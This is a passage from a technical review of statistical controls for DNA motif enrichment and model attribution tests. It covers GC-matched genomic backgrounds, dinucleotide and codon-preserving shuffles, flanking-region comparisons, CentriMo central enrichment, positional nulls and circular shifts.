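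Two windows can have the same propensity score for different reasons, one because it is rich in G and C and the other because it lies close to a gene. Matching on the score is meant to balance the two sets as a whole, so the windows in a pair may be quite different. It can also miss a difference in spread. If the foreground and the pool have the same mean GC content but the pool varies more, a regression with only a linear GC term gives every window the same score, and matching does not correct the difference. Adding a squared GC term often helps.

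### How HOMER, BiasAway and match_bkg choose a background

HOMER, a widely used motif-finding program, draws random genomic sequences and weights them so that their GC distribution resembles the foreground's. The forum thread *HOMER Results* quotes the program's documentation, which advises using the option "-gc" when the reported motifs are suspiciously GC-rich. This option balances total GC content instead of the content of CG pairs, which matters for motifs that contain the pair, such as GGGCGG.

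BiasAway draws background sequences from a pool that the user supplies or from ready-made pools for nine species. For each foreground sequence, its simpler genomic mode picks a random background sequence from the same GC bin. Khan and colleagues use bins one percentage point wide. A second mode measures GC content in 100-letter windows, moving 50 letters at a time, and searches for a background sequence whose windows have a similar distribution of GC content. This helps when composition varies within a sequence. For example, a sequence that is 70% GC in one half and 30% in the other contains GGGCGG by chance nearly four times as often as one that is 50% GC throughout.

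Tremblay's *Package 'universalmotif'* describes the function match_bkg as "HOMER-style". The function matches sequences on length as well as GC content, using 20 GC bins of five points each and ten length bins. Users who supply their own pool can also match on other properties, such as mappability. When a combination of bins has too few sequences, the function searches neighbouring combinations in widening rings. A step of one GC bin counts the same as a step of one length bin, even though five points of GC may affect the motif count much more. By default, the function uses each pool sequence only once, but if the whole pool is too small, it reuses sequences and issues a warning.

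BiasAway's narrower bins give closer GC matches when the pool is large, while match_bkg is more convenient when lengths vary or other properties need matching. Given a genome, match_bkg by default samples 10,000 random windows or ten times the number of foreground sequences, whichever is larger. This pool may contain few candidates at the rarest GC values, but users can increase the number of windows.

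### A comparison on 43 ChIP-seq datasets

Worsley Hunt and colleagues tested ten backgrounds when they introduced BiasAway. They used 43 human ChIP-seq datasets and 166 motif models, and computed enrichment with oPOSSUM-3. Because each experiment targeted a known protein, they could check whether that protein's own motif ranked among the five most enriched. They also fitted a line to all the motifs' enrichment scores against their GC content. A steep slope means enrichment depends on composition, which suggests a badly matched background.

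With random genomic sequences as the background, the scores favoured GC-rich motifs in some datasets. Shuffles that preserved adjacent letter pairs removed this bias and placed the right motif in the top five in more than 60% of the datasets. Real sequences matched on GC content performed best overall. BiasAway's and HOMER's GC-matched sequences performed similarly on most measures, but the rate at which the right motif ranked in the top five was 11 percentage points higher with BiasAway's.

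This is good evidence for matching GC content, but weaker evidence for preferring BiasAway to HOMER. Eleven points is about five of the 43 datasets, and BiasAway's developers ran the comparison. They exported HOMER's background sequences and scored them in oPOSSUM-3, so the test does not cover the weighting HOMER applies in its own analysis.

In *An end-to-end ChIP-seq workflow*, Tremblay (2026) shows how matching changes the size of motif enrichments in 5,318 peaks for VAL1, a protein that represses genes in the plant *Arabidopsis*. Against a background from match_bkg, the AT-rich motifs were barely more common in the peaks than in the controls, while the motifs that Tremblay considers genuine were several times as common. Some of the repetitive motifs were still statistically significant, but with thousands of sequences, even a slight mismatch can produce a small p-value.

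### Checking the match

The first check is to plot the distribution of each matched property in the foreground, the pool and the background on the same axes. BiasAway draws these plots for GC content and length. It also draws heat maps of adjacent letter pairs, which are useful because sequences with equal GC content can still differ in their number of CG pairs.

A standardised difference puts a number on the gap between two means. With means $m_f$ and $m_b$ and standard deviations $s_f$ and $s_b$ in the foreground and background, it is

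$$d = \frac{m_f - m_b}{\sqrt{(s_f^2 + s_b^2)/2}}.$$

In the GC table, the foreground averages 52.2% and a random draw 41.8%, which gives $d = 1.19$. A common rule of thumb is that $|d|$ should be below 0.1, but a strict match matters more for properties that strongly affect the result.

Foreground and background windows can have the same mean GC content but different rates of chance motif matches. Suppose half of the foreground windows have 40% GC and half have 60%, while every background window has 50%. The standardised difference is zero, but GGGCGG occurs by chance 1.6 times as often in the foreground as in the background, because its expected rate rises much more between 50% and 60% GC than it falls between 50% and 40%. The problem is visible in the plot, where the foreground has two peaks and the background has one, and in a comparison of the standard deviations.

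Another check is to train a classifier to separate foreground from background using only the matched properties. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random foreground window scores higher than a random background window, with ties counting as half. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two sets apart. In the GC table, ranking windows by GC content gives an AUC of 0.79 against a randomly drawn background.

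The classifier has to be flexible enough to detect differences in the shape of a distribution. In the example with equal means, ranking windows by GC content gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, but a decision tree could separate the two sets perfectly. Since a flexible classifier can also memorise its training data, the analyst should measure the AUC on windows held out from training. With 100 held-out windows in each set, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04, so an AUC of 0.54 could easily be noise. With 5,000 in each, the standard error is below 0.006, and 0.54 indicates a real mismatch.

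If the match is poor, the analyst can change the bins, enlarge the pool or try another method. Davis and colleagues note that this is possible because matching comes before the main analysis. The choice should depend only on the balance checks, not on the enrichment each background gives.

### Problems that balance checks miss

A background can pass every check and still contain real binding sites. An experiment may miss a site because its signal fell just below the threshold, or because the protein binds there only in another cell type. Suppose the motif occurs in 60% of foreground windows and 5% of windows the protein never binds, a 12-fold enrichment. If one background window in ten is an unrecognised binding site, the background rate rises to 10.5% and the enrichment falls to 5.7-fold. Careful matching can increase this contamination, because missed sites are often in the DNA most similar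 to known binding sites.

Tremblay's VAL1 analysis excluded only the windows around reported peaks, so weaker VAL1 sites could still enter the background. A stricter analysis would also exclude regions that pass a looser threshold or that appear as peaks in related experiments. High model scores in the background may reflect missed sites or model errors, so telling them apart requires independent evidence. Removing background windows merely because they contain the motif would force the chance rate towards zero and make almost any foreground look enriched.

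Reusing background regions causes a different problem, since repeated windows make the background look larger than it is. If a region appears $w_i$ times, the effective number of regions is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose a background of 100 windows contains 80 regions used once and one region used 20 times. Its effective size is about 21. If the repeated region contains GGGCGG, that one occurrence is counted 20 times. The GC distribution can still look perfectly matched, so Davis advises users of nearest-neighbour matching to count how often each region appears.

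Near-identical regions cause the same problem even when their coordinates differ. Young and colleagues kept only one promoter from each group of recently duplicated genes, which reduced their set from 432 to 314. The same filter makes sense for a background pool, especially one rich in repeats.

Even a well-matched background is only one random draw. In the forum post *Extracting background utilized by Homer for motif finding*, gkunz reported that identical HOMER commands selected different backgrounds and returned notably different motifs, but had not yet confirmed that the backgrounds were the cause. Analysts can test for this by repeating the draw several times and reporting how much the results vary. They should also save the random seed and the coordinates of every background region so that others can reproduce the comparison.

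## Shuffling sequences

A shuffled sequence is a copy of a real sequence with its letters in random order. Shuffling gives each input its own control with the same GC content, however unusual, but the control keeps only the natural features that the shuffling method is designed to preserve.

### Single letters

The simplest shuffle keeps only the letter counts. *uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual procedure, which swaps the last letter with one chosen at random, then repeats on the sequence without its last letter. This makes every arrangement equally likely.

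A single-letter shuffle is a poor control for most DNA. At 40% GC, 4% of adjacent pairs would be CG if letters were independent, but the share in the human genome is about 1% because CG readily mutates to TG. The shuffled sequence therefore has roughly four times as many CG pairs as the original. It also tends to have too many copies of GGGCGG and too few of many patterns that contain TG.

### Letter pairs

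A dinucleotide-preserving shuffle keeps the count of every adjacent letter pair. According to Jiang and colleagues, Altschul and Erickson's *Significance of Nucleotide Sequence Alignment* (1985) contains the first published method that makes all such arrangements equally likely.

The method treats a sequence as a walk through a graph. The graph for AGACAT has a point for each of the four letters and an arrow for each adjacent pair: A→G, G→A, A→C, C→A and A→T. The sequence is a walk from A to T that uses every arrow once. Any other such walk spells a sequence with the same adjacent pairs.

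A careless walk can get stuck. If it goes straight from A to T, it has nowhere left to go and four arrows remain unused. Altschul and Erickson avoid this by choosing each letter's last exit before the walk begins:

1. For every letter except the final one, pick one outgoing arrow at random as its last exit.
2. Check that the last exits lead from every letter to the final letter. If they don't, pick again.
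3. Put each letter's other arrows in random order, ahead of its last exit. The final letter has no last exit, so put all its arrows in random order.
4. Start at the first letter and follow the arrows in the chosen order until none remain.

In AGACAT, the last exit from A has to be A→T. If it were A→G, the last exits would lead from A to G and back to A without reaching T. The other two exits from A can come in either order, which gives AGACAT or ACAGAT. Of the 6!/3! = 120 distinct arrangements of the six letters, only these two keep the same adjacent letter pairs.

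Step 2 fails two times out of three in this example. The uShuffle program replaces this trial and error with an algorithm that David Wilson published in 1996. The algorithm follows random arrows from each letter until it reaches the final letter or a letter already connected to the final letter. When the path returns to a letter, the new arrow out of that letter replaces the old one, which removes the loop.

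### Longer words and short sequences

The same walk can preserve the counts of words of any length $k$ if each point stands for a word of $k-1$ letters. Jiang and colleagues found that uShuffle took about 1.5 times as long as a single-letter shuffle for $k = 2$ and twice as long for $k = 3$, so speed is rarely a reason to use the simpler method. The number of available arrangements is a more serious constraint, and the table lists it for AGACAT and for a 19-letter sequence that fits the CTCF motif.

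| Word counts kept | AGACAT | TGGCCACCAGGGGGCGCTA |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 120 | 349,188,840 |
| Letter pairs | 2 | 6,300 |
| Three-letter words | 1 | 8 |
| Four-letter words | 1 | 1 |

The CTCF sequence has only eight arrangements, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/8. Shuffling the whole 512-letter window is therefore better than shuffling only the short stretch that an attribution marks. Some shuffles of a short sequence will reproduce the original. The analyst should keep them, because the null includes the original arrangement and discarding it makes the p-value too small.

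Even long windows have few possible arrangements when $k$ is large. Two stretches can swap places only if the same $(k-1)$-letter word comes before both and the same $(k-1)$-letter word comes after both, as with G and C in AGACAT for $k=2$. In a random 512-letter window with equal letter frequencies, on average about 126 pairs of positions share a five-letter word, about eight share a seven-letter word, and only 0.5 share a nine-letter word, so a shuffle that preserves ten-letter words will almost always return the window unchanged.

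The words a shuffle preserves must also be shorter than the pattern being tested. A shuffle that preserves the counts of all $k$-letter words also preserves the count of every shorter pattern, so the p-value for the count of any pattern of $k$ letters or fewer is always 1. *Selection against Spurious Promoter Motifs Correlates with Translational Efficiency across Bacteria* tested whether bacterial genomes avoid certain six-letter promoter patterns. Its shuffles preserved the counts of three-letter words, so the six-letter counts could still vary.

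Between these limits, the best $k$ depends on the claim. Ding, Lorenz and Chuang (2012), in *CodingMotif*, a method for finding motifs in protein-coding DNA, argue against preserving words longer than two letters. CG mutation acts on two letters at a time, and they know of few mutational processes, apart from repeats, that would create longer patterns. Many functional patterns are only six to eight letters long, so a null that keeps longer words would also keep part of the signal. *Genomic mid-range inhomogeneity correlates with an abundance of RNA secondary structures* recommends longer words, because the difference between real and randomised sequences gradually shrank as the randomisation preserved longer words. That study concerned composition over longer stretches, so its null was meant to include short patterns. For motif searches, Ding and colleagues' argument is more relevant.

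### Sampling from a Markov model

A Markov model generates a new sequence instead of rearranging the original. *Association of the Matrix Attachment Region Recognition Signature with coding regions*, a study of the worm *C. elegans*, describes the first-order version. The program draws the first letter from the overall letter frequencies, then draws each later letter with probabilities that depend on the letter before it. It estimates these probabilities from the counts of adjacent letter pairs in the original. Higher-order models use the previous two or more letters.

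An exact shuffle reproduces the original counts every time, while a Markov model reproduces them only on average. For example, if a program draws 512 independent letters at 60% GC, their GC content has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. A shift of that size changes the chance rate of GGGCGG by roughly a fifth. This variation is a disadvantage when the claim concerns one window with known composition.

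The advantage of a Markov model is that the analyst can fit it to other data, such as the whole genome, and generate sequences of any length. But it needs enough data to estimate its probabilities, which an exact shuffle doesn't have to do. The study of mid-range inhomogeneity advises using a word length only if the rarest word occurs at least ten times in the frequency table. A typical 512-letter window of human DNA contains only about five CG pairs, so even a first-order model fitted to that window alone is unreliable.

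### Shuffling within windows

Shuffling a whole sequence spreads its composition evenly. Suppose a 512-letter window is 40% GC except for a 100-letter patch at 80%. Under the independent-letter model, the window contains about 0.42 copies of GGGCGG by chance on one strand, nearly all in the patch. After the whole window is shuffled, every part is expected to have about 48% GC, and the expected count falls to 0.09. The GC-only classifier from earlier would mark the patch, and the shuffles would make the SP1 pattern there look much more surprising than it is.

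Shuffling within smaller windows keeps the patch roughly in place. BiasAway can do this while preserving $k$-letter words. By default, Khan and colleagues use the same overlapping 100-letter windows as for GC matching. If a program shuffles overlapping windows one after another, a letter can move through several, so the local composition still blurs a little. Non-overlapping windows prevent this movement but put fixed boundaries in the sequence. Very small windows allow few arrangements and, like backgrounds matched over a short stretch, keep too much of the motif's own composition.

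### Keeping the protein

In protein-coding DNA, each group of three letters, called a codon, specifies one amino acid or a stop signal. Most amino acids have several synonymous codons. A shuffle that ignores codons scrambles the protein, so a difference from the null may reflect constraints on the protein instead of any regulatory pattern in the DNA.

In *Paradoxical G-quadruplex distribution in coronavirus genomes reveals functional constraints*, Tanigawa and Iwaki (2026) searched 31 coronavirus genomes for G-rich sequences that can fold into four-stranded structures. They made 10,000 pair-preserving shuffles of each genome. On average, the real genomes contained 0.56 times as many of these sequences as the shuffles, and Tanigawa and Iwaki suggest that selection removes them. But almost all of a coronavirus genome encodes protein, and the amino acid sequence restricts where runs of G can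 occur. A shuffle that preserved the encoded proteins might have shown a smaller depletion or none.

Exchanging synonymous codons keeps the protein and the codon counts, but it can change the letter pairs where codons meet. When Ding and colleagues assumed independent codons in the coding sequences of mouse chromosome 19, 32% of hexamers (six-letter words) had p-values below 0.05 and 19% had p-values above 0.95. These extreme p-values became much less common when they shuffled synonymous codons, which suggests that letter pairs at codon boundaries caused many of them. Across all mouse coding sequences, the independent-codon model produced 1.6 times as many CG pairs as the real data.

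A dicodon shuffle also preserves the counts of letter pairs that span codon boundaries. *Analysis of tetra- and hepta-nucleotides motifs promoting -1 ribosomal frameshifting* used DicodonShuffle to randomise 22,703 bacterial genes 1,000 times each, keeping every gene's protein, codon usage and counts of adjacent letter pairs. For example, the codons GCT and GCC both encode alanine. If an A follows each of them, swapping the two codons changes the sequence but preserves all three properties.

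### The hypothesis a shuffle tests

*Modelling Is More Versatile Than Shuffling* points out that a single-letter shuffle implicitly assumes a zero-order Markov source, in which each letter is independent of the others. For a pair-preserving shuffle, the corresponding assumption is a first-order source. Let $N_{ab}(x)$ be the number of times letter $b$ follows letter $a$ in sequence $x$, and let $p_{ab}$ be the probability of that step. The probability of the sequence is

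$$P(x) = P(x_1)\prod_{a,b} p_{ab}^{\,N_{ab}(x)}.$$

Under a first-order Markov process, two sequences with the same first letter and the same pair counts have the same probability, whatever the transition probabilities $p_{ab}$, so the analyst can shuffle without estimating them. The exact null hypothesis is that one such process, with the same transition probabilities at every position, generated the whole sequence. If the shuffle preserves counts of $k$-letter words instead, the process has order $k-1$.

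Real DNA violates this hypothesis in many ways unrelated to the motif under test, including repeats, the three-letter pattern of codons and local changes in GC content. Suppose a 500-letter window at 60% GC contains one chance copy of GGGCGG. Shuffled windows contain 0.36 copies on average, so the p-value for finding at least one is about 0.30. If the copy lies inside a stretch repeated three times in a row, the window contains three copies and the p-value falls to about 0.006. This p-value is too low because shuffling breaks up the repeat, so the three copies are counted as separate chance events.

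Rejecting this null is common. *Widespread turnover of a conserved cis-regulatory code across 589 grass species* (Hale, Hsu et al., 2025) compared likely regulatory regions from five grasses with pair-preserving shuffles. Of 704 plant motifs, 514 were enriched in at least one species, and 377 in all five. Much of this enrichment may be genuine, since regulatory DNA contains many binding sites. However, when 73% of motifs are enriched, enrichment is weak evidence that a particular protein matters. One check would be to reorder the positions within each motif and count how many of the resulting meaningless patterns are also enriched.

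*An Orc1 initiator-specific motif (ISM)-related region limits ORC–ssDNA binding* (Kawakami, Chichibu and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 sets of pair-preserving shuffles to test whether local composition alone could explain motif enrichment at certain sites in the yeast genome. A small p-value in such a test rules out letter-pair composition as the full explanation, but repeats could still explain the enrichment. The motifs also came from running discovery software on the same sites. Counting the chosen motif in the shuffled sets without repeating that search tends to make the p-value too small. Running the software on every shuffled set would correct this.

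### Too many significant hexamers

Ding and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with coding sequences around the binding sites of GABP, a protein whose motif contains CCGGAAG. They made 100 dicodon shuffles and, for each of the 4,096 possible hexamers, computed the fraction of shuffles with at least as many copies as the real data. Three of the four hexamers that match the motif on either strand had p-values of 0.02 or lower, and the fourth had 0.09. But 1,643 hexamers, or 40%, had p-values of 0.02 or lower. If the null had been correct, no more than about 120 would have done so on average. For another protein, NRSF, 1,908 hexamers had p-values that low.

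They explain that a large fraction of the letters in these sequences are probably under selection, which distorts a null built by shuffling the same sequences. They prefer a null fitted to all human coding DNA. CodingMotif uses this null to calculate the exact distribution of each hexamer's count, and the four hexamers that match GABP ranked first, with p-values of $10^{-21}$ or lower.

The comparison changes both the null and the resolution of the p-values, since the external null comes with exact p-values while 100 shuffles can't resolve anything much below 0.01. More shuffles would have helped to rank the hexamers but would not have removed the excess of small p-values. Selection is a plausible cause of that excess, as is any other structure that the dicodon shuffle destroys. Overlapping hexamers would multiply the effect of such structure, because one repeated stretch raises the count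 of every hexamer inside it.

An external null has its own weakness, because the sequences under study may differ in composition from the reference. Ding and colleagues also tested coding regions that have changed unusually little during evolution. They found 13 hexamers with p-values of $10^{-30}$ or lower, several of which contained more than one CG pair. Functional patterns could explain this, but so could a higher overall CG content in these regions than in the average human gene.

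### Shuffled sequences as training data

Researchers also train models on shuffled sequences, as examples of DNA without regulatory activity. *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions* (Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher, 2020) compared shuffled sequences with real genomic sequences matched on GC content and repeats. The positive examples were 300-letter stretches of accessible DNA from five human cell lines. The researchers trained two small neural networks and a gapped $k$-mer support vector machine, a classifier that compares sequences by the short words they share, and held out chromosome 8 for testing.

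Each model did best against the kind of negative it had trained on, but the loss from switching was very unequal. The support vector machine had the following average AUCs:

| Negatives in training | Tested on the same kind | Tested on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-preserving shuffles | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Matched genomic sequences | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Most of the performance behind the high AUC of 0.96 depended on the negatives being shuffled. Models trained on genomic sequences were also better at two harder tasks, recognising DNA that is accessible in only one cell type and predicting measured enhancer activity.

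Keeping longer words made the shuffled negatives harder to tell apart from real sequences. When seven-letter words were kept, the shuffles had about 46 matches to known motifs per 300 letters, compared with 47 in the real sequences. A shuffle this strict leaves most motifs intact, so it would make a poor null for motif content. GC matching of the genomic negatives failed for the most GC-rich sequences, and the models learned to use GC content to classify sequences.

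These models are small by current standards and were trained only on the study's examples, so the gaps may differ in size for large models trained on whole genomes. The study still shows that a composition screen can miss a shortcut. Pair-preserving shuffles have the same letter and pair counts as the positives, yet the models could distinguish them without learning much about regulation.

### When a shuffled input looks artificial

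Krützfeldt and colleagues traced much of the problem to eight-letter words. Natural DNA uses some of these words far more than others, partly because of repeats and runs of a single letter. A pair-preserving shuffle breaks up the common words and creates rarer ones. A 300-letter sequence contains 293 overlapping eight-letter words, so a network can add up many slight differences. In the study, the networks' first layers responded to rarer words when trained on shuffled negatives than when trained on genomic negatives.

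Shuffling can invalidate a test that runs a trained network on the shuffled copies. If the network learned to give low scores to artificial sequences, the null distribution will be too low even where no motif is involved. Suppose the highest-scoring frame averages 2.0 in real windows without a binding site, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and 1.0 in shuffled windows, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both distributions are normal, a window that scores 3.0 has a p-value of 0.00003 against the shuffles but 0.16 against the real windows. A test that only counts motif matches doesn't have this problem, because a motif scanner applies the same rule to every sequence.

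A shuffled null can also hide real effects if the network gives shuffled sequences high or erratic scores. This can happen when the network was trained only on natural DNA, because its training did not teach it sensible outputs for shuffled sequences. The same concern applies when an attribution method uses shuffled sequences as reference inputs.

Analysts can check for this by running the network on unbound genomic windows and on shuffled copies of them. Neither set should contain many binding sites, so the predictions and the test statistic should have similar distributions in both. If they differ, matched genomic windows are the safer null for anything the network computes. Analysts also have to draw the shuffles at random. For each training example, Krützfeldt and colleagues made 200 shuffles and kept the one that shared the fewest eight-letter words with the original. That is reasonable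 for a training set, but a null distribution built this way would contain too few chance matches, and its p-values would be too small.

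## Flanking regions and position as controls

The DNA on either side of a target is already part of the real window, so using it as a control avoids artificial inputs. Stretches a few hundred letters apart usually have similar regional GC content and chromatin state (how tightly the cell packs the DNA). They also share many measurement biases, such as the extra sequencing fragments from a region the cell carries in extra copies. An analyst using a background from elsewhere in the genome would have to match each of these properties separately.

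### Comparing a target with its own flanks

Suppose the target is an annotated 19-letter CTCF motif. The analyst adds up the attribution scores over the motif, then over 19-letter stretches at set distances on both sides, for example 50 and 100 letters away. If $S_i$ is the target's score in window $i$ and $F_{i1}, \dots, F_{im}$ are the scores of its $m$ flanks, the difference within the window is

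$$D_i = S_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F_{ij}.$$

The test statistic is the average of $D_i$ across windows. To build its null distribution, the analyst picks one of the $m+1$ stretches at random in each window, treats it as the target, recomputes the average, and repeats this many times. The test assumes that the stretches are interchangeable when there is no effect.

Taking differences within each window removes the variation between windows, just as permuting labels within GC groups removes the variation between groups. Suppose the average scores of 100 windows have a standard deviation of 4, and stretches within a window vary independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The targets score 0.3 higher than their surroundings on average. Comparing the targets with flanks from 100 other windows gives a one-sided p-value of 0.30. Comparing each target with one flank from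 its own window gives 0.017, and comparing it with the average of two flanks gives 0.007.

The analyst has to choose the target without looking at the scores, because the highest-scoring frame outscores its flanks even in a map of pure noise. The flanks should also be as long as the target, especially when the score is a maximum, because a longer stretch is more likely to contain a high value.

### Central enrichment in ChIP-seq peaks

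Biologists use the same comparison to work out which motif a protein binds directly. *MochiView*, a program for browsing genomes and analysing motifs, relies on the expectation that a directly bound motif lies under the centre of the ChIP-seq peak. A motif that is common in the peak regions for another reason, such as a different protein regulating the same genes, may lie elsewhere.

Bailey and Machanick (2012), in *Inferring direct DNA binding from ChIP-seq*, turned this expectation into a test called CentriMo. The program takes equal-length regions centred on peaks, usually 500 letters long, and finds the best match to a motif in each. It discards regions with no reasonably good match, then counts how many of the remaining matches fall within the central $w$ positions. If a motif of length $d$ were equally likely to start anywhere in a region of length $L$, each match would fall there with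 probability

$$p = \frac{w}{L-d+1}.$$

A binomial test compares the count with this probability. For a 15-letter motif and a central width of 100, $p$ is 100/486, so about 206 of 1,000 matches should be central by chance. If 260 are central, the p-value is about 0.00002. CentriMo tests every width up to half the region and multiplies the p-value by the number of widths, which gives about 0.005 here.

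The test was most useful on difficult data. For the protein NFIC, only 13% of the regions contained a good match to its known motif. A conventional analysis with shuffled sequences as the control ranked this motif 85th of 532, while CentriMo ranked it first. In the Nanog data, motifs for the partner proteins Sox2 and Oct4 were more enriched overall, but a six-letter pattern resembling Nanog's known motif had a sharper central peak. Changing the last letter of that pattern from A to C or T greatly reduced the central enrichment. This agrees with a laboratory experiment in which the same changes to a binding site stopped Nanog from binding.

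In the Smad1 dataset, neither of the two Smad-family motifs tested showed central enrichment (p-values above 0.99). Bailey and Machanick suggest that Smad1 mostly binds indirectly through Oct4, whose motif ranked first, but they acknowledge that Smad1's own motif may differ from those tested or that the experiment may have failed. In each of ten other datasets, the top CentriMo motif belonged to the assayed protein, a relative or a complex containing it. The same was true of the conventional analysis in nine of the ten, so position added little when the signal was strong.

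*The DNA-binding network of Mycobacterium tuberculosis* used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead, which compares the whole distribution of motif positions with a uniform one. This avoids choosing a width for the central region, but a significant result does not by itself show that the motifs are concentrated at the centre.

Worsley Hunt and colleagues measured how far central enrichment extends in about 340 ChIP-seq datasets. They estimated the background rate of best matches using positions more than about 200 letters from each peak's highest point, then found where the rate nearer that point fell to roughly the background level. The enriched zone averaged 209 letters wide in human data, and about 61% of peaks had a sufficiently strong match inside it. In 92% of experiments with replicates, these peaks were significantly more likely than the others to appear in both replicates, which is good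 evidence that peaks with a strong match in the zone are more reliable.

The zone ranged from about 50 to 350 letters wide, so no single flank distance suits every protein. A flank 50 letters from the centre will often still be inside the zone.

### When flanks are a poor control

Plotting the average difference between target and flank against distance, for several flank widths, can reveal most of the problems with this control.

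Flanks often contain motifs for partner proteins. In peaks for the protein E2f1, Bailey and Machanick found that the motif for GABPA was most common about 50 letters on either side of the centre. Worsley Hunt and colleagues found CTCF motifs concentrated off-centre in peaks for RAD21, part of a protein complex that holds DNA strands together. For NFYB and ESRRB, they also found second copies of the protein's own motif close to the first.

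A model that uses a partner motif should give it high scores. Suppose the target averages 6 and ordinary flanks average 1, but half of the flanks 50 letters away contain a partner that scores 5. The average difference between target and flank drops from 5 to 3 at that distance and recovers further out. Widening the flanks and averaging per letter makes the dip shallower, because a short motif fills less of a wide flank. Repeats can also produce dips at fixed distances, as the motifs in the TBP peaks suggest. To identify the cause, the analyst can scan the flanks for known motifs. Worsley Hunt and Wasserman (2014), in *Non-targeted transcription factors motifs are a systemic component of ChIP-seq datasets*, found that a small set of motifs, including CTCF-like and ETS-like motifs, was repeatedly enriched across hundreds of datasets, so these are good candidates to check first.

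Composition can also change between the centre and the flanks. Suppose GC content falls steadily from 60% at the centre to 45% at 200 letters on either side. Under the independent-letter model, GGGCGG is 5.6 times as common at the centre as it is 200 letters away, so a GC-rich target can score higher than the flanks without any specific effect. At 50 letters from the centre, the ratio is only 1.5. Symmetric flanks cancel a steady trend across the window, but not a peak at the centre.

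With a gradient like this, the difference grows smoothly with distance as GC content changes. Unrelated patterns with the same composition as the motif should show the same growth. Using nearer flanks or a second set of windows with a similar gradient reduces the bias.

Lesluyes, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Differential motif enrichment analysis of paired ChIP-seq experiments*, show how much a second set of sequences can help. Their version of CentriMo can test for motif enrichment in any part of a region, not just the centre, and compare it with enrichment in the same part of other sequences. They examined 500-letter windows around the starts of genes. Among promoters bound by FOS, MYC or STAT3, ranking by position alone put motifs of the SP and KLF families first, and no motif from the assayed protein's own family ranked above 125th of 884. When they compared bound promoters with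 unbound ones, the STAT3 motif rose to first, the best-ranked motif labelled FOS from 288th to 11th, and the best MYC-family motif from 365th to 63rd.

SP and KLF proteins bind GC-rich patterns, so higher GC content near gene starts could explain the original ranking. Lesluyes and colleagues did not test this explanation, and real binding by these proteins at many promoters would have a similar effect. In either case, comparison with the flanks could not distinguish features specific to the bound promoters from features that most promoters share.

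A network can also spread the target's attribution into the flanks, because each of its internal units responds to a stretch of input, called its receptive field, that may be much wider than a motif. Suppose a motif produces a total attribution of 10, with 6 on the motif and 2 on each adjacent 19-letter stretch. The difference between the motif and a flank is then 4 for adjacent flanks and 6 for flanks beyond the spread. The difference therefore rises with distance and then levels off, even if composition is constant. Narrow flanks right beside the target reduce it the most. To confirm the cause, the analyst can insert the motif into unrelated sequences and measure how far from it the scores change.

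Another problem with flanks near the end of the window is that many networks pad the ends with zeros, which gives the letters there artificial neighbours on one side. For SP1, Han and Kim found the highest-attributed position at 5 in the 512-letter window, although the motif was at 244. They take this as further evidence that the model was not using the motif, but it could also be partly an edge effect. Moving the window 100 letters along the genome would help distinguish these explanations. A peak caused by the DNA would move 100 letters within the window or drop out of it, while an edge effect would stay at position 5. If scores depend on distance from the edge, the analyst should leave out the affected flanks or use longer windows.

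### Simulating a positional null

An attribution method that favours the centre of every window will score a central target above its flanks regardless of the sequence. Comparing the target with its flanks cannot correct for this bias, and detecting it requires a positional null.

Han and Kim simulate theirs from the observed starting positions of the motifs. Across their five proteins, position alone raised the expected coverage to between 1.6 and 2.0 times its value under uniform placement. An analyst can build this null as follows:

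1. Record where the annotated motif starts in each window, preferably in windows set aside for this purpose.
2. For each test window, draw one of these starts at random and place a frame of the motif's length there.
3. Measure how much of that window's real motif the frame covers, and average over all the windows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times to obtain the null distribution of average coverage.

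A null that samples motif start positions at random from the test windows will sometimes draw a window's own start and cover its motif perfectly. Han and Kim acknowledge that their null is not independent of the data. This overlap hardly matters with thousands of windows, but their held-out set for SP1 had only 65 annotated windows. Drawing from all 65 would raise the expected coverage by about 0.015, which is half of SP1's uniform chance value. Excluding each window's own start avoids this increase.

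The start positions should come from data similar to the data being tested, because the spread of motifs varies between experiments. *Cell Context Dependent p53 Genome-Wide Binding Patterns and Enrichment at Repeats* applied CentriMo to data on the protein p53 from two cell lines and to a reference set of known binding sites. The motifs were most tightly centred in the reference set and most widely spread in one of the cell lines. A positional null built from the reference set would be too strict for that cell line.

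This null can still be too lenient for a method that always flags the centre. Suppose the starts of a 19-letter motif follow a bell curve around the middle of a 512-letter window, with a standard deviation of 40 letters. Frames drawn from the same curve cover 13% of the motif on average, but a frame that always sits in the middle covers 19%. With enough windows, that difference is highly statistically significant, even though the method uses no information from the sequence.

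Swapping whole attribution maps between windows controls for position bias. The analyst pairs each map with the motif position from a randomly chosen window, recomputes the average coverage, and repeats. The null distribution then preserves both where motifs lie and where the method tends to assign high attribution. A method that always highlights the centre has the same coverage after every swap, so its p-value is 1. Only a method whose highlighted region moves with the motif from window to window can exceed this null.

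As with GC content in the yeast example, position can be part of the effect. The TATA box lies about 30 letters before the start of many mammalian genes, so a positional null tests only what a model has learned other than this location.

### Circular shifts

A positional null suits a single target in each window. When the annotations cover many parts of a long sequence, the analyst can instead join the ends of the attribution track to make a circle, rotate it by a random number of positions, and recompute its overlap with the fixed annotations. Except where the ends meet, rotation preserves the correlation between neighbouring scores and the lengths and spacing of high-scoring clusters, but it breaks their alignment with the annotations. It doesn't require rerunning the model.

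Geneticists use circular shifts to test whether markers associated with a trait fall in particular genes or regions. *Uncovering Networks from Genome-Wide Association Studies via Circular Genomic Permutation* treats the whole genome as one circle and rotates the markers' association p-values around it. *The genomic signature of trait-associated variants* instead made 20,000 sets of shifts within chromosomes, which also preserves the number of associated markers on each chromosome. *Convergence of evidence from a methylome-wide CpG-SNP association study and GWAS* tried two cut-offs, the top 1% and the top 5% of results. It picked whichever gave the more significant result and repeated that choice in every shifted dataset, so the null accounted for the advantage of choosing. The same precaution applies when an analyst tries several cut-offs for high attribution scores.

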